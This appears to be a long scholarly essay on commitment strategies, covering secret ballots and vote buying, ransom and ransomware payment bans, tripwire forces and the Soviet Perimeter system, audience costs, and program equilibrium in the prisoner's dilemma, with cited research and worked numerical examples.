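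They also used the fall in turnout after a reform to estimate how common vote buying had been, because people who cannot sell their votes have less reason to vote. In American states and British constituencies, turnout fell less in places that were more economically and socially developed. This fits their explanation, but it also means that vote buying was probably declining before the secret ballot was introduced, so a simple comparison of elections before and after the reform would overstate the ballot's effect. Turnout could also fall for other reasons, such as when people could not vote because they could not read the official ballot.

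*The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections* examined bribe prices and spending at more than 500 elections and concluded that candidates redirected their money after Britain adopted the secret ballot. Teorell and Kuo (2017), in *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, studied fraud in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930. They found that the Australian ballot, along with laws that took the vote away from some citizens, reduced vote buying and intimidation. But the ballot also led to more fraud in registration and ballot handling, which secrecy did not prevent.

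### What a buyer can still see

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but anyone at the polling station can see who turns up, so a vote buyer can still pay people to vote or stay home. Suppose a supporter of the buyer's candidate would gain 4 from voting but lose 5 in time and trouble, while an opponent would gain 4 and lose only 3. A payment of just over 1 is enough to bring the supporter to the polls or keep the opponent at home. Each payment improves the candidate's margin by one vote, and the buyer can check that both people did as they agreed.

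In *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (2012), Morgan and Várdy showed that paying opponents to stay home is never the best strategy under open voting, because buying their votes works better. Under a secret ballot, the best strategy is to pay lukewarm supporters to vote and lukewarm opponents to abstain. In their model, the secret ballot can even increase vote buying. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found a real case in newspapers from rural New York. After the state adopted the secret ballot in 1890, reports of parties paying people to vote gave way to reports of parties paying opponents to stay away.

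A buyer can also work out votes from the results. *Vote Buying* (2023), on the Global Anticorruption Blog, notes that this is easier in small precincts. A unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. British officials reduce the risk by mixing ballot papers from different polling stations before counting them.

The secret ballot protects only voters who believe their vote is secret. In the constructed example, a voter who risks losing 100 will give way if they think the agent has more than a 4% chance of finding out how they voted, because the expected loss then exceeds the 4 they gain from voting freely. A buyer may therefore be able to sway votes by spreading a rumour that he can see the ballots. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* examines whether an offer to buy a vote can make people doubt that their ballot is secret.

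An old trick gives the buyer proof of how a voter voted. He fills in an official ballot and gives it to the voter, who puts it in the box and brings out the blank one the officials gave him. The buyer pays for the blank ballot, fills it in and gives it to the next voter. Officials can stop this by numbering each ballot on a detachable stub and checking the number before the ballot goes into the box.

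Phones have made it easier for voters to prove how they voted. Italy has banned camera phones from polling booths since 2008. New Hampshire banned voters from publishing photographs of their marked ballots in 2014, but a federal appeals court struck down the law on free-speech grounds, partly because the state could not show that anyone was using such photographs to sell votes. A photograph is weaker evidence where voters can exchange a marked ballot for a new one before leaving the booth.

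Postal voting removes the booth, so a relative or employer can watch someone fill in the ballot. Online voting from home creates the same problem in Estonia, so the country lets people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper vote replaces it. A vote buyer who has watched someone vote therefore can't be sure that the vote will stand.

### Elections without receipts

Designers of electronic elections want voters to be able to check that their votes reached the count, but this can also let voters prove to a buyer how they voted. In a simple system, the voter's computer scrambles the vote with a secret random number, and the election office publishes the scrambled votes next to the voters' names. Voters can look for their own entries, but they can also give the random number to a buyer. The buyer then scrambles the promised vote with that number and checks whether the result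 matches the published entry.

In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra proposed that voters should be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to, a property they called receipt-freeness. In their basic scheme, the election authority chooses the random numbers used for scrambling. It publishes a scrambled "yes" and a scrambled "no" in random order, and a voter in a private booth learns which is which. The voter then publicly chooses one of the two. A vote buyer sees the choice but does not know what it means, so the voter can lie about it as easily as tell the truth.

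A single authority could read every vote, so Benaloh and Tuinstra also designed a version that divided the work among several authorities. In 2000, Martin Hirt and Kazue Sako showed that voters could still construct a receipt in that version. Even when voters cannot construct a receipt, a buyer can pay them to abstain or demand their login details. In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson suggested letting voters make up false login details. The buyer could use these to cast a vote that looked normal, but the system would later discard it.

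### The family's offer

A voter has no reason to regret the secrecy rule, but a family whose child has been kidnapped may badly want to escape a ban on paying. Reinhard Selten analysed the family's position in *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1977). A calculating kidnapper would gain nothing by killing the hostage and would face a heavier sentence if caught, so his threat to kill is not credible. But he might do it in anger, and Selten assumed this became more likely the further the family's offer fell short of the demand.

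In a hypothetical example, a family values a hostage's life at 1,000. The hostage has a 25% chance of dying if the family offers nothing, and this chance falls steadily to zero as the offer rises to the full demand. If the hostage dies, the family pays nothing. The example leaves out the chance that the police recover the money.

| Kidnapper demands | Family's best offer | Chance that the hostage dies | Kidnapper's average income |
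|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| 250 | 125 | 12.5% | 109 |
| 300 | 50 | 21% | 40 |

The kidnapper does best to demand 200. The family pays in full, since offering nothing would carry a 25% chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 250. If the kidnapper had known beforehand that the family could not pay, he would have had no ransom to justify the risk of prison and would have left them alone, saving them 200. Once he has taken the hostage, however, being unable to pay leaves them 50 worse off on average.

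A family cannot make its refusal to pay ransom credible by itself. A government that expects many kidnappings can build a reputation for toughness by refusing one demand, but few families expect a second kidnapping.

### Italy freezes the family's money

Italy used the law to keep families from paying ransoms. It had suffered hundreds of kidnappings for ransom, peaking at about 75 in 1977. A law of March 1991 ordered magistrates to freeze the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse and close relatives living with them. It also invalidated insurance against ransom demands. Schelling had written that one way to escape extortion is to have one's assets legally impounded.

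Kidnapping for ransom became rare in the 1990s, but it had already fallen to around ten cases a year by the late 1980s, as the police became better at catching the gangs. The new law therefore cannot explain most of the decline. Families could also try to get round the freeze by borrowing from friends, and the freeze gave them a reason to hide the kidnapping from the police, who might otherwise have helped.

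The law also allowed magistrates to authorise a ransom payment as part of an operation to catch the kidnappers. In 1997 a gang seized the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini, sent pieces of his ears to pressure the authorities, and released him the following February after his family paid with official consent. Such an exception makes the ban less cruel, but it also gives kidnappers a reason to hurt hostages so that the authorities will allow payment.

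### Governments that refuse to make concessions

In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988), Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler argued that, contrary to the common view, a government's promise never to give in will stop terrorists from taking hostages only under strict conditions. The terrorists must believe the promise completely and gain nothing from a failed kidnapping, and the government must never face a case in which refusing would be worse for it than giving in.

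A constructed example shows why these conditions matter. A group gains 50 if the government gives in and loses 5 if the government refuses. The government loses 40 if it gives in, including the harm from later kidnappings that this encourages. It usually loses only 20 if it refuses, so it refuses. But one time in ten the hostages are schoolchildren, and the government would lose 100 by refusing, so it gives in. The group then gains 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 on average, so taking hostages is worthwhile. If the publicity from a failed kidnapping were worth 6 to the group, it would gain 1 even when the government refused, and no promise to refuse would deter it.

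Governments with firm policies against concessions have often made exceptions. The United States has had a no-concessions policy since the 1970s, but the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in 1985 and 1986 to win the release of Americans held in Lebanon. Israel exchanged more than 1,000 prisoners for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, in 2011.

Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), found that concessions lead to more kidnapping. They tracked kidnappings over time in three groups of countries, sorted by how often each country made concessions. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the figure was 26% to 57%. Because these estimates come from historical records rather than an experiment, they could exaggerate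 the effect, since a terrorist group that is gaining strength may both win more concessions and carry out more kidnappings. Governments also often hide what they paid.

In the RAND review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Michael Jenkins found little convincing evidence that the policy protects Americans. He still saw other reasons to keep it, such as denying money to terrorists.

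The two findings are compatible, since ransoms may encourage kidnapping in general while one country's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach and learn their nationality later. Ransoms from one government can also make it worthwhile to kidnap people from several countries. A country's refusal therefore helps travellers of every nationality but harms its own hostages.

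Refusing to pay can put hostages at greater risk. In a 2017 study for the think tank New America, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found that 81% of European hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 25% of Americans. Some of this gap may reflect the captors' greater hostility to the United States. In 2014 the Islamic State killed the American journalists James Foley and Steven Sotloff after releasing several Europeans held with them, reportedly for ransom. Foley's family said that officials had warned them they could face prosecution if they paid. In 2015 President Barack Obama kept the ban on government concessions, but the Justice Department indicated that it would not prosecute families for paying.

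Secret payments undermine a policy of refusal more than open ones would. In 2013 the G8 governments publicly rejected ransom payments to terrorists. A year later, *The New York Times* estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, mostly from European governments that denied paying. The kidnappers knew these governments paid because they had received the money, so the denials could not deter them.

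### Britain's plan for ransomware

Britain plans to ban some payments to criminals who use ransomware, software that locks or steals an organisation's data to extort payment. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that the ban would cover public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban was not yet law in early December, and the government intends to put it in the National Security Bill. The government called the ban the first of its kind, though North Carolina and Florida already forbid state and local bodies to pay.

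The government had proposed requiring organisations outside the ban to tell officials before paying, so that officials could block some payments. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government has dropped this plan. Medium and large organisations will instead have to report an attack within 72 hours and disclose any payment afterwards.

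Criminals can recognise a hospital or a council, but they may not know which companies the ban covers, because the government will tell infrastructure operators privately and, for security reasons, will not publish a list. A commitment that attackers cannot see deters them much less. Suppose an attack costs a gang 1 and brings in 5 on average from a victim who is free to pay. The gang has no reason to attack victims it knows cannot pay, but if it cannot tell which ones they are, attacking remains profitable until the ban covers 80% of its targets.

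The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents to its consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The respondents chose to take part, so their support is weak evidence that the ban would work. Some worried that organisations would pay through foreign companies, or that penalties would punish crime victims a second time. Others expected criminals to switch to targets the rules didn't cover. A commentator in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* wanted the ban to include firms that run other organisations' computer systems, because these firms could otherwise pay on a client's behalf.

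Many respondents wanted exceptions where refusing could have severe consequences, as in hospitals. According to *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*, in Infosecurity Magazine, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, has said there will be exemptions for national security. An attacker who knows about such exemptions may target the systems whose failure would do the most harm, for the same reason that Italian kidnappers could hope to gain from cruelty.

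Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, doubted in its *UK moves forward with plans for mandatory reporting of ransomware attacks* (2025) that the ban would change attackers' behaviour. Ransomware gangs often break in wherever they find a weakness. If a gang never considers whether its victim can pay, the ban does not prevent the attack but removes one way of recovering the data. Good backups would reduce the harm from refusing to pay and so make the refusal easier to keep. But the £90 million that the government is offering alongside the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban will not cover.

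## Tripwire troops, automatic retaliation and public threats

Governments have tried to take away their own ability to stay out of a war, usually to protect an ally, much as a ban on ransom takes away a victim's ability to give in. The best-known case is West Berlin, the part of the city that American, British and French forces held during the Cold War. It lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, and its garrison of some 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have held off the Soviet army around it. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) quotes what Schelling wrote in 1966 about what so few soldiers could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Such a force is called a tripwire. It is too small to stop an attack or even slow it much, but the deaths of its soldiers would draw a stronger country into the war.

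### How a weak force commits a strong country

In a hypothetical example, a challenger gains 10 by seizing a city, and the defender loses 30 if it does not fight. If they go to war, each loses 100. Once the challenger has moved, the defender would rather lose 30 than 100, so its threat to fight is not credible and the challenger advances.

Now the defender stations soldiers in the city, and the challenger cannot take it without killing them. Suppose a government that ignored those deaths would lose another 80 in standing at home and abroad. It would then lose 110 by conceding, which is worse than war, so it would fight. A challenger who sees this stays away. Commitment is worth 30 to the defender, and the challenger gives up the 10 it would have gained.

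The soldiers add almost nothing to the defender's strength, but they restrict its choice, and the challenger can count them. The tripwire would fail if the deaths added only 40 to the loss from conceding, because the total would be 70 and the defender would still back down. A tripwire that makes war certain has to add more than 70.

Schelling compared this with the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, under which liability depends on who could still have prevented an accident after the other person no longer could. A commitment leaves that last chance with the other side. Someone who parks a car across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to hit it. In Berlin, the troops were already in place, so the Soviet Union would have had to start the fighting.

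This makes it easier to deter an action than to force one. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded in November 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months, the troops only had to stay where they were, and he let the deadline pass.

### Threats that leave something to chance

It was hard to believe that the United States would certainly start a nuclear war over one city, but Schelling argued that deterrence did not require certainty. A war could begin without anyone choosing it, through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre, and a crisis makes such accidents more likely. A country can therefore credibly threaten to create a risk of war even if nobody would believe a threat of certain war.

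Suppose the challenger in the example has already taken the city, and the defender sends tanks towards it, which creates a risk *r* of war. The challenger can withdraw and get nothing, or hold on and either gain 10 if there is no war or lose 100 if there is. Holding on brings 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r* on average, so withdrawing is better if *r* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

| Risk of war | Challenger's average result from holding on | Defender's average loss if the challenger then withdraws |
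|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10% | −1 | 10 |
| 30% | −23 | 30 |
| 100% | −100 | 100 |

If a defender would lose 30 by conceding, it gains from creating a one-off risk of war of up to 30%, provided this makes the challenger withdraw. The challenger will not accept a risk above 9%, so the defender can deter it with any risk between 9% and 30%, even though the defender would never choose certain war. A challenger who expects such a risk does not advance in the first place.

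The risk has to come from something the threatener does not fully control. If a government says it will decide at the time whether to fight, the other side may guess that it will decide not to. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, on which either side may slip despite its best efforts. In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin for about 16 hours. Neither government wanted a battle, but a nervous gunner could have started one. After Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private messages, the tanks withdrew a few yards at a time.

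The two sides can also compete over who will bear more risk. If each week of a standoff carries a 5% chance of war, the challenger would accept one week to win the city but not two, which carry a 9.75% chance. The defender would accept six weeks (26.5%) to avoid losing it. If both know this, the challenger gives way at once. If they misjudge each other, both may hold on, and a side that has survived six weeks may be tempted to stay for a seventh, since it now faces only that week's 5% risk.

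### The Soviet Perimeter system

Schelling imagined a pure form of this threat, a box that would spin a roulette wheel every day and start a war if the wrong number came up. The box would keep running until the other side complied, and its owner would not be able to stop it. The more automatic the device, he noted, the less reason an opponent has to test its owner's nerve.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was intended to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it. The high command could activate the system in a crisis, and sensors would then detect the light, tremors and radiation of any nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and the high command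 had gone silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The documented system automated every step except the last, which was left to officers. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered removing people altogether and decided against it. But officers with standing orders to launch may have had little real discretion, and the public account relies on a few insiders. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has published little about how it works now.

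The Soviet government never announced Perimeter, and most Americans could first read about it in 1993, when the analyst Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. Suppose an attacker with the challenger's payoffs has never heard of the system and believes that destroying Moscow would cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, when Perimeter actually keeps it at 90%. The attacker expects to gain 4.5 and strikes. Both sides then face a 90% chance of a war that the system could have prevented if the attacker had known about it.

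Perimeter was still useful to Soviet leaders as insurance, though not as a commitment. Yarynich argued that it made a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait instead of launching at once. It also eased leaders' fear of being unable to retaliate, whether or not the enemy knew about it. Secrecy made it harder for the enemy to find ways to disable the system.

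Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump on 31 July 2025. The next day Trump said that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

### Threats made in public

A leader can also make retreat harder by making threats in front of voters. The political scientist James Fearon used the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and then backing down. In his 1994 model, two governments in a public crisis can attack, back down or wait, and their audience costs rise as they wait. If the costs rise far enough, neither will back down. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders can make more convincing threats because voters can remove them from office. Union officials likewise make it harder for themselves to back down when they stir up their members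 before wage talks.

In the Berlin example, an audience cost above 70 would make the defender fight, just as the soldiers' deaths did. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this tying hands, because the leader bears the cost only by backing down. He contrasted it with sinking costs, in which a leader bears the cost in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

A defender can sink costs to show a challenger that it is determined to fight. Suppose some defenders would lose 120 by conceding the city and would therefore fight, while others would lose only 30, and the challenger cannot tell which kind it faces. A determined defender would pay up to 100 to prevent the attack, since it would otherwise have to go to war, while a half-hearted one would pay no more than 30. If a defender spends 40 on a mobilisation, the challenger can conclude that it is determined. The spending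 changes the challenger's beliefs without changing whether the defender would fight. DuPont's sunk plant was different because it also made later production cheaper.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops sends both kinds of signal, because it costs money and makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. In Slantchev's model, leaders sometimes bluff.

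### Do voters punish empty threats?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) looked for audience costs by asking more than a thousand American adults about an invented crisis in which one country invaded another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. About a third disapproved of the first president and about half of the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by sending troops. Respondents mostly attributed their disapproval to damage to the country's reputation.

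A 16-point gap alone does not make a threat credible, because war can also reduce a president's support. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) therefore measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that presidents could control the size of the audience cost before fighting began, and could make it so large that they had a political incentive to fight a war they would not win.

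Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that part of the gap Tomz measured reflects opposition to threatening force, because the president who backed down had made a threat and the other had not. That opposition gives a leader no reason to carry the threat out. Reiter and Poast cite surveys showing that presidents can greatly reduce public disapproval of a retreat by explaining it well. An opponent who expects this will take the threat less seriously, much as Schelling's house seller would if the buyer could cheaply cancel the bet.

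Historians and political scientists who examined real crises were more sceptical. Snyder and Borghard's 2011 article *The Cost of Empty Threats* found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders usually avoided threats that would bind them, and voters cared more about whether a policy was right than whether it matched an earlier statement. Authoritarian governments also did not see democratic threats the way the theory assumes. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion after studying about a dozen crises between great powers.

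The Syrian case fits their view. Barack Obama said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons there would cross a "red line". After a large chemical attack in August 2013, he proposed air strikes, then accepted a deal to remove the weapons. In polls at the time, more Americans opposed the strikes than supported them.

But audience costs may be larger than they appear in the historical record. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that leaders who fear a heavy penalty will avoid empty threats, so the largest penalties go unobserved. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some respondents to read about an empty threat. However, respondents judge a president in an invented crisis within a few minutes, without hearing from the opposition or living through the consequences. Together, the historical and experimental evidence suggests that audience costs exist, but that leaders rarely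 risk large enough ones to make an otherwise unbelievable threat believable.

### Do small forces deter attacks?

A tripwire depends on a similar reaction from voters, who have to be angrier about dead soldiers than afraid of a war. Reiter and Poast doubt that voters will react this way. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after attacks killed Americans there in 1983 and 1993. Those peacekeepers were not defending an ally against invasion, however, so their withdrawal is weaker evidence about a place like Berlin.

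Reiter and Poast's second objection is that an attacker may strike even when it expects intervention, if it can win before help arrives. Such a quick conquest, or fait accompli, may put the attacker in a strong defensive position and make a counterattack look not worth the losses. In the Berlin example, suppose killing the garrison normally brings a 20% chance of war, but finishing the conquest in three days cuts this to 5%. The challenger would then expect to gain 4.5 and would advance.

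Their main case is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and insisted on a victory too fast for the Americans to respond. The North attacked in June.

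This is good evidence that Stalin cared about how many Americans were there. But the troops were not the only thing that had changed. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast consider another explanation, a January 1950 speech in which US Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside America's defences. They reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a deception. The small force failed to deter the attack, but the United States intervened within days, which Stalin had wrongly thought speed would prevent.

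They also argue that a substantial British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914. German generals expected Britain to join the war eventually but thought its army would arrive too late to matter. A token force would only have confirmed what they already believed, but a large one would have slowed the march on Paris, on which the German plan depended. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it, and Belgium's neutrality made such a deployment politically difficult.

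### American opinion about dead soldiers

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested public reactions more directly. In a 2018 article on the website Good Authority, they described an experiment in which 1,200 people compared invented invasions that varied in 15 ways. The table shows how some of these differences affected support for American intervention.

| Feature of the scenario | Change in support, in percentage points |
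|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the invaded country, instead of none | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there, instead of none | about +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the invaded country | about +5 |
| Intervention would probably fail, instead of almost certainly succeeding | about −15 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, instead of several hundred | about −17 |

Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment tested only whether their presence mattered. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward added attacks on the troops. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and more because respondents wanted revenge than because they were concerned about reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Musgrave and Ward concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers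 assume.

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, takes the opposite view, arguing that nationalism makes the defending country honour its commitment once its soldiers are under attack. Surveys may understate this effect because respondents are reacting to hypothetical casualties, without having seen funerals on television.

Even a weak public reaction could deter an attack, because a tripwire does not have to make war certain. In the Berlin example, the challenger stays away if it thinks the chance of war is above 1 in 11. Killing the garrison would therefore deter it if that raised the chance from 6% to 10%, but not from 1% to 5%. The threshold rises with the value of the territory, so a challenger that would gain 50 instead of 10 would accept any risk below one third. The size of the public's reaction therefore matters most when the attacker wants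 the territory badly or thinks it can keep the war small.

### Forces in the Baltic states

The NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are the clearest modern parallel to Berlin. In 2016 NATO decided to station four multinational battle groups of about 1,200 troops each in these countries and Poland. A RAND war game that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours. Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 suggests that such estimates may overstate its army's abilities, but the distances in the Baltic states are short.

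NATO has been moving towards larger forces, as Reiter and Poast recommended. Germany formally established a brigade in Lithuania in 2025 and plans to bring it to about 5,000 people by the end of 2027. In *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), the Dutch lieutenant colonel Stijnman argues that even brigades of 3,000 to 5,000 troops are too small to stop an invasion. Stijnman draws on the war in Ukraine, where drones and other sensors have cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from days to minutes. Russia could destroy visible troops in the first hours, while NATO, as a defensive alliance, would find it politically hard to strike first even if it saw an attack coming.

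Stijnman therefore wants NATO to rely more on dispersed equipment that is hard to detect, with a limited but credible number of soldiers. The difficulty is that troops have to be visible to commit their governments but hidden to survive. On Schelling's reasoning, their vulnerability makes the commitment work, because an attacker who destroys them brings their countries into the war. Stijnman's worry is justified if those governments would hesitate after the deaths, or if Russia could seize what it wanted before they responded. Stijnman supports the argument with lessons from Ukraine and earlier war games, which show how troops might fare but cannot show how 32 governments would react to their deaths.

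### What peace in Berlin can prove

Henry Kissinger remarked that deterrence "can only be tested negatively, by events that do not take place" (quoted in Echevarria 2018, *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*). The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, but this could be because the garrison deterred it or because it never wanted to.

The decades of peace are stronger evidence that the garrison worked if an attack was otherwise likely. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the garrison would have deterred any attack and a 50% chance that it was useless. If the Soviet Union had an 80% chance of attacking during those decades without a deterrent, the peace should raise the observer's confidence in the garrison to 83%. If that chance was only 20%, confidence should rise to just 56%.

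The archives suggest that a Soviet invasion of West Berlin was unlikely. According to Reiter and Poast, neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade, and the Soviet and East German governments did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. They worried about refugees leaving for the West and about how NATO would react if they closed the border. This weakens the most famous example of a successful tripwire but does not settle whether the tripwire worked, because leaders may not bother to plan an attack they already consider hopeless. Several deterrents could also explain the two governments' concern about NATO's reaction, including American nuclear weapons and the much larger Western armies in West Germany.

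Reiter (2025) argues in *Tripwire Force Deployments* that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send small contingents to Europe as tripwires. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, Eisenhower and Kennedy tried to make American deaths less likely, to avoid being dragged into an unwanted war. Yet Kennedy also sent 1,500 more soldiers to West Berlin in August 1961, too few to change the outcome of a battle. The garrison could also have committed the United States to fight even if no one had planned it.

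Governments tend to send troops where they expect trouble, so comparing many countries can make troops look useless or even harmful. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) used data since the Second World War to compare American forces on an ally's territory with forces stationed nearby. They argue that troops in the country signal a firm commitment, while nearby forces leave opponents less sure of what the United States would do.

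The absence of war is even weaker evidence of how dangerous the crises were. Schelling noted that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe. Suppose an observer thinks every Berlin crisis carried the same risk of war, equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Three crises without a war, in 1948, 1958 and 1961, should lower the probability that the risk was 20% only from 50% to 35%.

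## Programs and contracts that depend on the other side's commitment

A conditional commitment depends on what the other player does or commits to, as in "I will cooperate if you bind yourself to cooperate too", whereas an irreversible investment in a plant or a $5,000 bet binds the player who makes it regardless of the other side's commitments. The value of conditional commitment is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

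| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Player 1 cannot escape this by committing alone. If player 1 visibly gives up the ability to defect, player 2 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so player 2 defects and player 1 gets 0. Committing to defect leaves both with 1. Randomising does not help either, because if player 1 commits to cooperating with probability *p*, player 2 averages 1 + 4*p* from defecting and only 3*p* from cooperating. Player 1's best unconditional commitment is therefore to defect, which player 1 would do anyway, so the value of commitment is zero.

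If player 2 moved first, player 1 could solve the problem by promising to copy player 2's move, which would leave player 2 a choice between payoffs of 3 and 1. When both choose at once, neither can see the other's move in time, so the promise has to depend on something that exists beforehand, such as the text of the other side's commitment.

### Ruling out some options

In 2009 Ludovic Renou, partly with Sophie Bade and Guillaume Haeringer, studied a milder kind of commitment, in which each player publicly rules out some actions and then both choose simultaneously from those they have left. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, explain that players in these models usually keep more than one action because this lets them credibly threaten to punish a rival who does not cooperate.

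A constructed example adds a third action, fighting, to the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −0.5, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Player 1 fights | 2, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Defecting is still best whatever the other player does, so without commitment both defect and get 1. Suppose both first rule out defecting but keep the option to fight. Each then does better to cooperate than to fight, so both cooperate and get 3. If only one player ruled out defecting, the other would defect. The first player would then fight, which brings 0.5 instead of the 0 from cooperating, and the defector would get 0 instead of 3. A player who had also given up fighting could only cooperate and would be easy to exploit.

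This method has two limits. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who ruled out defecting while the other ruled out nothing would get 0.5 instead of 1. And the method does not help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where ruling out one of the two actions amounts to committing to the other.

Being able to commit only to certain groups of actions can even hurt a leader. In one of Bizzotto and colleagues' examples, two firms compete on quantity, and each would produce 5/11 of a unit if neither could commit. The leader has to commit either to an output between 1/8 and 1/3 or to one outside that range. If it stays outside, the follower may expect it to produce only 1/8 and so produce a lot itself, which makes 1/8 the leader's best choice. To avoid this, the leader commits to the range and produces 1/3, earning about a third less than if neither firm could commit. In another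 equilibrium, the follower expects 5/11 and the leader loses nothing.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), players submit computer programs instead of actions. Each program can read the text of the others before it outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get a payoff of 3. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's program defects, so player 2 gets at most 1. The same holds with the players reversed, so neither can gain by changing programs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea back to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard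 in 1988.

This equilibrium is fragile because the programs' texts have to match exactly. If one player adds a comment or a blank line, both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. Two people who had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would almost certainly get a payoff of 1 each.

The method extends to any game. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's part and a punishment for anyone whose text differs. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least this minimum.

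In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1, which allows very unequal deals. Suppose the shared text makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate 40% of the time. Player 1 then averages 1.2 while player 2 averages 4.2. Player 1 still has no reason to submit a different program, because doing so would earn at most 1.

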